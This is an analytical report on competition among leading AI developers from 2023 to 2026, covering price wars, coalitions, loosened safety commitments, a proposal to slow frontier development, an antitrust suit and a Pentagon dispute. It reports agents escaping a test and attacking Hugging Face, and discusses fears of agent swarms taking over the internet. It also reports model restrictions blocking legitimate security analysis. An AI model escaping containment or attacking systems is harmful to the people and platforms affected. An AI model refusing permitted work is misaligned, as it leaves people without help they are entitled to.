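Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT. Pichai has since said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later, so the code red may mostly have changed the timing. Google took far longer to catch up. Goldman (2025) recalled in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Google's first Gemini model, in December 2023, brought a backlash over inaccurate images and text. Google led Epoch's index for a few weeks in spring 2025,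 and again when it released Gemini 3 that November.

By late 2025 OpenAI was the company under threat. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s lead under pressure as rivals start to close the gap* described Gemini 3 as widely thought to have overtaken GPT-5. On 1 December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red in a memo that called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI postponed work on advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and AI agents for health and shopping (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Altman told staff that OpenAI would not scrap these projects.

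OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later and regained first place on Epoch's index, but the model already existed when the code red began. Altman had promised in his memo a model that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that outside customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. The code red's clearest effect was to move staff and computing power to ChatGPT.

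The emergency was short. The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push* reported that, on the day GPT-5.2 came out, Altman said Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's numbers less than the company had feared. OpenAI expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. It also soon resumed its postponed advertising plans. OpenAI announced the ads on 16 January 2026 and began testing them on some American users by 9 February, ten weeks after the memo (Goldman 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*).

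ChatGPT was still well ahead of Gemini in users when OpenAI declared the code red. It had 800m weekly users, while Gemini had 650m monthly users, a looser count that includes people who use the product only once a month. Both code reds therefore came from companies defending a dominant product, Google's search engine and OpenAI's chatbot. They are weak evidence of how a developer responds when all it has lost is first place on test scores.

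### Chasing Anthropic in coding

In March 2026 OpenAI changed its priorities again, this time while it ranked first on Epoch's index. Anthropic was winning business customers with Claude Code, and Simo told staff that these gains should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI could not let "side quests" distract it, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. OpenAI then shut down its video-generation app, Sora, and scaled back its shopping plans, as Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported.

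In April, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported that Google's leaders were also anxious about falling behind and were trying to unite several separate coding projects. Google also set up a "strike team" to improve its coding models. According to Android Authority, engineers at Google DeepMind believed that Anthropic's models were better at programming, and Brin told staff to "urgently bridge the gap".

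OpenAI ranked first on a broad index but still treated itself as behind, because a competitor was taking its most valuable customers. In this case it responded to a lead in sales rather than a lead in general capability.

### Cutting prices

OpenAI then competed on price. In June 2026 it released three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and soon afterwards cut Terra's price by 20% and Luna's by 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*. Coding agents use a lot of tokens, and many companies had begun to worry about the cost. In July OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, admitted to employees that the company had been trying to catch up in coding, and said that heavy users of Claude Code were looking for alternatives after receiving "a very high bill" (Quartz, 2026).

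OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, examined spending by about 120,000 companies that use OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. OpenAI's share of what they spent on the two developers rose from a quarter at the start of 2026 to about half in September. Because OpenAI had cut its prices, the same money probably bought more tokens from OpenAI than from Anthropic.

Data from Ramp, a finance company with 70,000 business customers, showed a closer contest. OpenAI passed Anthropic in mid-September for the first time since December, but Anthropic was narrowly ahead again by the end of that week. Both samples lean towards young technology companies, which may switch suppliers more readily than large firms.

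Customers also moved for reasons other than price. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, called GPT-5.6 the main reason Retool now mostly uses OpenAI, and estimated that it costs him about 20% less. But he also objected to Anthropic's policy of keeping Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, which Anthropic said was for trust and safety. Retool's contracts promised customers that it would delete their data, so it never used the model. Other customers disliked the restrictions Anthropic had built into Fable 5, and a US export-control order took the model offline for eighteen days in June. The spending data don't distinguish the effect of these problems from that of cheaper models.

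OpenAI's growth also picked up after the cuts. In the table below, OpenAI's results and Anthropic's third-quarter loss come from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. Anthropic's growth rates come from TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI sees quarterly revenue rise by nearly 50% to $10bn*, and the other second-quarter figures come from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

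| Company and quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second | $6.7bn | 18% | Loss of $10.1bn |
| OpenAI, third | $10bn | About 50% | Loss of $10.9bn |
| Anthropic, second | $11.6bn | 140% | Small profit |
| Anthropic, third | $17bn | About 47% | Loss of $0.6bn |

OpenAI's losses here are calculated from an adjusted margin, which probably leaves out some costs. The Next Web put the second-quarter loss at $12.3bn. OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently, so growth rates are a better comparison than dollar amounts. OpenAI went from growing much more slowly than Anthropic to growing about as fast. But Anthropic was growing from a larger base, so its reported lead in quarterly revenue still widened, from $4.9bn to $7bn.

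Business customers explain much of OpenAI's recovery. They supplied about 40% of its revenue at the start of the year, and by September they supplied more than consumers did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. If businesses supplied a little under half of second-quarter revenue and all of the $3.3bn increase that followed, their spending would have roughly doubled in one quarter. That is about the most it could have grown unless consumer revenue fell.

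The trailing developer's price cuts pushed Anthropic, the leader, to compete on cost. In late September, Anthropic began releasing its Claude 5.5 models, which it promoted as cheaper and more efficient.

### Buying a way back

Meta and Elon Musk's companies were further behind, but they had large existing businesses that could pay for their efforts to catch up. After the disappointing launch of its Llama 4 model in 2025, Meta invested $14.3bn in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, which agreed to buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60bn. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* described both as responses to OpenAI and Anthropic pulling ahead.

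Meta also hired researchers directly from OpenAI. Goldman reported that by December 2025, dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta or Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Such hiring can narrow a gap because the follower gains the people that the leader loses.

By August 2026 both companies had produced competitive models. SpaceX's Grok 4.6 scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' index and just below Fable 5. Meta's new models performed well at much lower cost, and one was small enough to run on a laptop. But a Meta employee told Axios the company still felt behind the leading developers, and a portfolio manager said neither company had caught up. Musk predicted the next Grok would "exceed all current models". In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI still shared first place on Epoch's index.

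These cases show that a developer can drop into the second tier and return within a year or two if its owner is willing to pay. It is unclear how much the purchases contributed, because both companies also spent billions on staff and data centres over the same period, and either could account for much of the improvement.

### Cutting off access and disputing the leader's claims

Developers also sell their models to companies that build products on them, so they can hurt a competitor by cutting off access. In mid-2025 OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant ran on Claude. Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also promoting Claude Code to the same customers. OpenAI did not complete the purchase.

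In August 2026, after SpaceX's deal for Cursor, OpenAI similarly announced that it would end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models.

Only one of these cut-offs clearly came from a company that was behind. Anthropic earned far less than OpenAI in 2025, but OpenAI was ahead of SpaceX in August 2026. In both cases a developer refused to supply a customer that a competitor was taking over. The wish to avoid helping a competitor explains the cut-offs better than the developer's position in the race does.

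OpenAI also attacked Anthropic's prospects. In an April 2026 memo to shareholders, it said it planned to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and estimated that Anthropic would have 7 or 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027. Gigawatts here measure the electrical power that data centres can draw. OpenAI called its expansion "materially ahead", according to AllMind's *OpenAI slams Anthropic in memo to shareholders*, an automated news summary.

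The comparison is between OpenAI's goal for its own capacity in 2030 and its guess about Anthropic's capacity in 2027. Anthropic would have to roughly quadruple its capacity after 2027 to match that goal, but the figures do not show how far apart the companies would be in any one year. The criticism had some basis, because demand for Claude Code was causing frequent outages that spring. Even so, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue that quarter.

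Anthropic trails OpenAI in the consumer market. Around the time OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised to keep Claude ad-free and ran a Super Bowl commercial that seemed to criticise OpenAI's plans (Axios, *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

### Does falling behind weaken safety practice?

The best-documented case is Google's response to ChatGPT. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal, drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. The employees said staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products were told not to get in the way of generative AI tools. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told reviewers that products would still need a perfect score in areas such as child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness,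 Google's term for reducing bias.

Before Bard's launch, one employee who tested it called it "a pathological liar", and another reported that its scuba-diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In March Gennai overruled her team's assessment that Bard could cause harm and was not ready. The presentation described in Khaleej Times shows that the change was deliberate, since Google had created a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

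Google disputed parts of this account. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards. A spokesman said responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees considered Bard safer than competing chatbots. Still, Google's own documents and Gennai's statement both indicate that Google sped up its reviews and launched Bard after its reviewers had warned of risks.

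Causes other than falling behind also contributed. Google had forced out the two leaders of its ethical AI team in 2020 and 2021, and two employees said that most ethics reviews of products were voluntary. Google may also have been following OpenAI's example. ChatGPT had become very popular despite sometimes stating falsehoods, and Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a flawed product if the company called it an experiment. Such imitation would resemble Fernández Domingos and Han's finding that participants copied an opponent's risk-taking more strongly than they reacted to being behind.

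The evidence about OpenAI's code red is much thinner. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* reported that some staff had apparently wanted to delay the model to develop it further, though perhaps not for safety reasons. Simo denied that OpenAI had rushed the release and said that GPT-5.2 was safer than earlier models on almost every measure, though the measures were OpenAI's own. The same day, OpenAI delayed its planned "adult mode" from December to early 2026 because it was still working on identifying teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). So it delayed at least one product for a safety reason while under pressure from Google.

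OpenAI and Anthropic have also made their written safety commitments depend partly on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. The revision allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risk had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

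Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The two companies argue similarly that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will carry on and set the pace, so the pause may not make anyone safer. In Gan's model, the other companies slowed only modestly when one held back, which supports part of this argument, but the chance of catastrophe still fell.

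The main objection is that these clauses loosen safety commitments when competition is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Relaxed standards could also spread, since one developer's weaker safeguards might give OpenAI grounds to weaken its own. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

It is also unclear whether a significant lead means a lead in revenue or in capability. If it means capability, leads of a few weeks might never be long enough to make a pause worthwhile under Anthropic's policy.

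The timing does not prove that either company changed its policy because it was behind. OpenAI revised its framework in the same month that it regained first place on Epoch's index from Google. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, it had not led that index for well over a year, but its revenue was growing quickly. Both may have been responding to how close the race was.

A leading developer can also lose customers to rivals by being careful. Anthropic restricted Fable 5 and kept customer data for 30 days for safety reasons, and both measures gave customers a reason to move to OpenAI. Anthropic has since let some customers control their stored data.

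### Has any developer given up?

None of the major developers in these episodes stopped building frontier models after falling behind. OpenAI came closest when it closed Sora, but it gave up video generation to concentrate on coding, where it was behind. The discouragement effect would instead predict a retreat from coding.

OpenAI's spending is further evidence against it. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10bn and an operating loss of $10.9bn, so its costs were about $21bn, compared with about $17.5bn at Anthropic, which had more revenue. These totals cover more than research, however, and part of OpenAI's money went on serving the vast majority of ChatGPT users, who do not pay.

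Some smaller companies dropped out. Inflection AI, a start-up that had built its own large models, largely stopped competing in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff.

The race models allow for both outcomes, depending on the size of the prize and how long leads last. Google and Meta can also pay for many more attempts than a start-up can. Even a large company can compete without aiming for first place. Meta's cheaper models, for example, suit customers who do not need the best one.

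## Do rivals combine against the leader or with it?

A developer that has fallen behind can also ally with other followers or with the leader. International relations scholars have studied the same choice among states, and some of their predictions apply to companies too.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that because no authority stands above states to protect them, each has to look after its own security, and a state that grows much stronger than the rest alarms them whatever it intends. He predicted that the others would balance by building up their own strength or allying against the strongest. In a contest to lead a political party, by contrast, he noted that losing candidates usually rally to the likely winner because losing does not threaten their survival. Political scientists call this bandwagoning, or siding with the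 strongest party to share in its gains.

Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats rather than power alone. After the Second World War the United States was the strongest state, yet most of Western Europe allied with it against the weaker Soviet Union, which was closer and seemed more aggressive. Walt thought bandwagoning, or allying with the threatening state, was rare and most likely among weak states with no allies available or near the end of a war whose outcome seemed settled. Randall Schweller objected in 1994 that Walt had considered only states giving in to a threat, while states also join the stronger side because they expect to gain from it.

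If companies behave as Waltz expected, followers should combine against whichever developer is ahead, and switch targets when another takes the lead. If they behave as Walt expected, they should combine against the developer most able and willing to damage their business, which may not be the leader. A developer that sells models to start-ups and then launches products competing with theirs would be an obvious target. Bandwagoning should appear mainly among small companies that depend on the leader's models and have no alternative supplier.

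The analogy with states has limits because companies can merge, as xAI did with SpaceX, while states rarely give up their independence. Companies can also own parts of each other. Court filings reported by the New York Times in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, so Google profits when one of its main competitors does well.

Two governments can sign a treaty limiting their missiles, but two companies that agree to limit their products can face an antitrust lawsuit. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Investment ties can also lead to lawsuits. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, claiming that it had undermined OpenAI by making OpenAI use only Microsoft's cloud. The judge dismissed their antitrust claim but did not let Microsoft force the dispute into arbitration, according to Law360's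 *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

Companies often make deals with each other, so an ordinary contract can easily look like an alliance. A coalition is good evidence of balancing only if its members trail the leader and exclude it, and the deal would make little sense without a leader to weaken.

### Four possible coalitions

| Coalition | Members | Stated aim | Outcome | Closest description |
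|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance, December 2023 | IBM, Meta and about 50 others, including AMD, Intel, Oracle and several universities | Open research and open development of AI | More members and shared tools, but no joint frontier model | Weak balancing |
| Open-weight camp, from 2023 | Meta, the French company Mistral and most Chinese developers | Let anyone download and adapt models | Cheap alternatives to the leaders' models, with no common plan | Ordinary business that hurts the leaders |
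| Investments in Anthropic, November 2025 | Microsoft (up to $5bn) and Nvidia (up to $10bn) | More computing for Anthropic, and Claude for Microsoft's customers | Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue the next year | Ordinary business |
| Political funds, 2025–26 | Leading the Future, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, against Public First Action, backed by Anthropic | Light national rules in place of state laws, against stronger safety rules | Companies still divided over state laws | A dispute over regulation |

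The AI Alliance comes closest to what Waltz predicted. When it began, OpenAI's GPT-4 had led Epoch's index for almost nine months, and neither OpenAI nor its partner Microsoft was a founding member. But Google and Anthropic, which were both behind OpenAI, were also missing. These absent developers all kept their best models closed. Two members, IBM and Meta, had commercial reasons to promote open models whoever was leading, since IBM sells software and consulting to companies that run them. The alliance worked on testing tools, education and policy rather than on a competing model. Anthropic, which had not joined, was the first company to overtake GPT-4.

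The wider group of open-weight developers does more damage to the leaders. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that Meta could release its models freely because it did not make its money selling access to them. Such a company can afford to drive down the price of its competitors' main product. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot put the same pressure on American developers' prices, but they also compete with Meta and with one another.

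Customers sometimes choose these models because the leaders restrict their own, so a leader can lose work without anyone organising against it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Claude's restrictions on cybersecurity questions prevented Hugging Face from using it to analyse the attack, so the company used GLM, an open-weight model from Z.ai.

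Microsoft and Nvidia backed both Anthropic and OpenAI, which was still far ahead in revenue, so their support for Anthropic is weak evidence that they were combining against the leader. Microsoft already owned about 27% of OpenAI, and Nvidia had announced plans to invest up to $100bn in it. Anthropic in turn agreed to buy $30bn of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which uses Nvidia's chips, so the two investors could expect to get back more in sales than they put in. Backing Anthropic also made Microsoft less dependent on a single supplier of models, which is a sensible precaution whoever is ahead.

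Two companies behind OpenAI took opposite sides over state AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100m in commitments, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, contributed personally. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20m to Public First Action, which was on the other side. Meta set up its own funds to oppose state regulation, which put it on the same side as Brockman. Anthropic's donation could be read as a smaller company balancing against the leader, but Meta's spending doesn't fit that reading.

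By November 2026 Anthropic was ahead in revenue, and its position on regulation was much the same. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed broad federal pre-emption, a national law that would override most state rules. These alliances reflected disagreements about regulation, which lasted longer than any company's lead.

### The leaders act together

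Leading AI developers had mostly competed with each other before July 2026, when senior employees at several of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

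Executives began saying similar things in early September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described companies that felt unable to slow safely on their own and wanted governments or competitors to impose restraint on everyone. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra days earlier.

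On 12 September the head of Anthropic proposed slowing down, for two reasons that had nothing to do with a competitor pulling ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

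He also explained that he had not supported calls for a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers. Current models could show what goes wrong, and he thought studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He was not asking companies to stop training models.

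Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access similar to an employee's to check whether it kept its safety commitments. He compared this with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic committed to it regardless of what others did. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, which would need government help. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Meanwhile, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States. These restrictions are balancing in Waltz's original sense, between states.

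The replies from Dario Amodei's competitors differed more than the headlines suggested. Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that this did not commit him to any policy. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

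Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Unlike a research slowdown, this would let developers keep racing, but embedded evaluators might be the only outsiders who could see their leads. Holding capabilities back would reduce the risk that the public misuses a model, but not the risk that a developer loses control of one in its own tests, as OpenAI did in July.

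This coalition does not fit the usual theories well. The company with the highest revenue proposed it, and the company with the top score on Epoch's index was the first to agree, so this was not a case of followers organising against a leader. Google stood to share in Anthropic's profits as a shareholder, but Musk and Hassabis did not stand to share in them simply by agreeing. Walt's theory comes closer, because the companies were responding to a danger, but the danger came partly from their own products. Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level on capability, so we cannot tell from this case whether a company with a large lead would have made the same offer.

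Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he outlined a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He also acknowledged a conflict in Anthropic's strategy, because a company in first place has more influence over others' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. thezvi replied that Anthropic could set the same example from second place or joint first, and that the standard it was setting was still far too low.

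It is doubtful that anyone slowed down, since the models that customers could buy showed no sign of it. The top score on Epoch's index rose by about eight points between early September and late November, compared with about three on the recent trend. That increase is smaller than the uncertainty around each score, and developers had probably done much of the work on these models before September.

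### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they are seeking an order to stop the conduct and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

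The plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and they cite the employees' July statement as a sign that coordination had begun earlier. They also cite Amodei, who had written that the government might need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations, and Altman, who said on 14 September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

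The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. The request is weak evidence, because a company that wanted to obey the law would also ask for permission. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence because it confirms private contact between competitors. But he did not say they had discussed how fast to develop their models, and the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement on that.

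The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must offer facts that suggest an agreement, not just show that competitors behaved alike. The evidence here differs by defendant. Anthropic made the proposal, OpenAI accepted part of it and described the talks, and Lehane named Google DeepMind as a participant. The published evidence against SpaceXAI is little more than Musk's three words, and he later said that research was unlikely to slow.

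The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for rules or an exemption. They do not claim that the safety concerns are false.

Challengers to such an agreement have a strong precedent. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify a ban on bidding by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. The companies' best answer is probably that they agreed on standards and inspection rather than on how much to produce, since courts often allow competitors to set safety standards together. It also helps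 that Anthropic and OpenAI each committed publicly to embedded evaluators. A shared limit on the rate of progress, which the essay also proposed, would be much harder to defend.

The plaintiffs may also struggle to show harm. Subscribers got better models that autumn, so the plaintiffs would have to show that progress would have been faster without an agreement.

The case was still at an early stage in mid-November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other companies and move its part of the dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let it separate. The ruling keeps SpaceXAI in the case but does not settle whether the companies agreed to anything.

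The companies also face a suit for the opposite reason. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and several other organisations asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing certain advanced models, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*. If both suits succeeded, the companies would have to stop some development but could not agree among themselves to do so. A law that set the pace of development would avoid this conflict, but Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

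### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Critics of the plan also argue that it would benefit the companies proposing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that competition for customers and investment makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list on the stock market, and he objected to letting the industry police itself. A slowdown makes it harder for followers to overtake the leader, so whoever is ahead when it begins is more likely to stay ahead.

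The American Conservative called the plan a cartel. It argued that start-ups could not afford to comply with the new rules, that an agreement with China might remove competition from cheap Chinese models, and that established companies could cut their spending without fear of falling behind. It compared the plan with a 1930s proposal by Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, for the government to let companies organise their industries through trade associations. The resulting New Deal agency let industries write their own codes of competition until the Supreme Court ended the scheme in 1935.

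One reply is that the rules would apply only to frontier developers. The American Conservative itself quotes Amodei describing regulation aimed at "all US frontier AI companies". But when he made similar proposals in January 2026, start-ups disputed that exemptions based on revenue would spare them the costs, according to Lawfare. Whether they would be spared depends on where a law set the threshold, and whether the threshold would rise as the cost of building a frontier model changed.

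The companies' behaviour only partly supports the cartel argument. OpenAI was making heavy losses, so a slowdown that let it spend less could help it even in second place. Altman's agreement doesn't, then, show that the plan is selfless. But Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing better models, and OpenAI had recently cut some of its prices sharply, which members of a cartel would normally try to avoid.

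According to Axios, Bores said OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, OpenAI opposed the kind of rule that supposedly protects large companies from small ones. That is evidence against the cartel theory, but it also casts doubt on how much binding oversight OpenAI wants.

The hardest objection to answer is that embedded evaluators could help companies run a cartel. The American Conservative compares them with railways' published prices, which allowed a cartel's members to catch anyone who offered secret discounts. Any agreement to hold back, whether for safety or profit, needs a way to detect cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing also becomes harder to sustain when each company is slow to see what the other is building. Embedded evaluators would therefore make a safety agreement more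 reliable and could do the same for a cartel. Evaluators who report on safety to a regulator or the public would help a cartel less than ones who tell each company how fast its competitors are moving.

The evaluators' independence matters too. The American Conservative says that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative also says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1bn over five years to act as an evaluator. The magazine does not show that either tie has influenced an evaluation, but a company that pays its own inspector creates a conflict of interest.

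Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that evaluators should be neither paid by the companies they check nor answerable to them, and point out that evaluators can currently warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They propose starting with a step that needs no agreement between competitors, which is for each company to publish who has the authority to stop a model and how long its safety checks take compared with building the model. A company could do this alone without slowing down, so the plaintiffs in the antitrust case would have little to object to, but this step would not slow the race by itself.

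## How does a leader's own government treat it?

By the time Amodei asked Washington for rules on frontier AI in September 2026, officials had spent much of the year intervening in Anthropic's business under older laws. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company, the Treasury had sought access to one of its models, and the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two others. The Pentagon dispute came first, in February, when OpenAI was still ahead in revenue and on Epoch's index. It therefore probably didn't begin as a response to Anthropic's lead, although Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI by September.

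### The Pentagon dispute

The American military was already using Claude in classified systems at the start of 2026. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites an Al Jazeera report that Claude played a part in the January operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision, and mass surveillance within the United States.

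The talks collapsed that winter. In February Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work.

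The Pentagon can make its case without claiming that Anthropic is disloyal. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued that the department's suppliers make weapons, so a model whose terms forbid weapons development is no use to them. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that Anthropic also ruled out "battlefield management applications". These bans are much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes, and Michael may have been referring to its general terms of service rather than its last offer in the talks.

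The military kept using Claude after the talks failed, including to support operations in the Iran war, according to the same article. That makes it harder to believe that Claude was an urgent danger to the department. It also shows how much the military had come to rely on one supplier, which made the supplier's restrictions a problem.

OpenAI had its own agreement with the Pentagon by early March. In a leaked memo, Amodei called it "safety theater", according to *Anthropic's Political Gambit* (2026), in which the small news site gentic.news summarised a report in The Information. OpenAI has since published the limits it says its contracts contain. They ban mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

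On paper, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly the limits it had rejected from Anthropic. The difference may be who interprets and enforces them. OpenAI has said that companies should help inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone", which suggests it leaves more of the judgement to the government. Without the full contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's limits bind the military as tightly as the ones Anthropic wanted.

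### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon issued two designations under separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. One law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers defence purchasing and defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). It refers to "any person" rather than an adversary and covers manipulating a product as well as sabotaging it.

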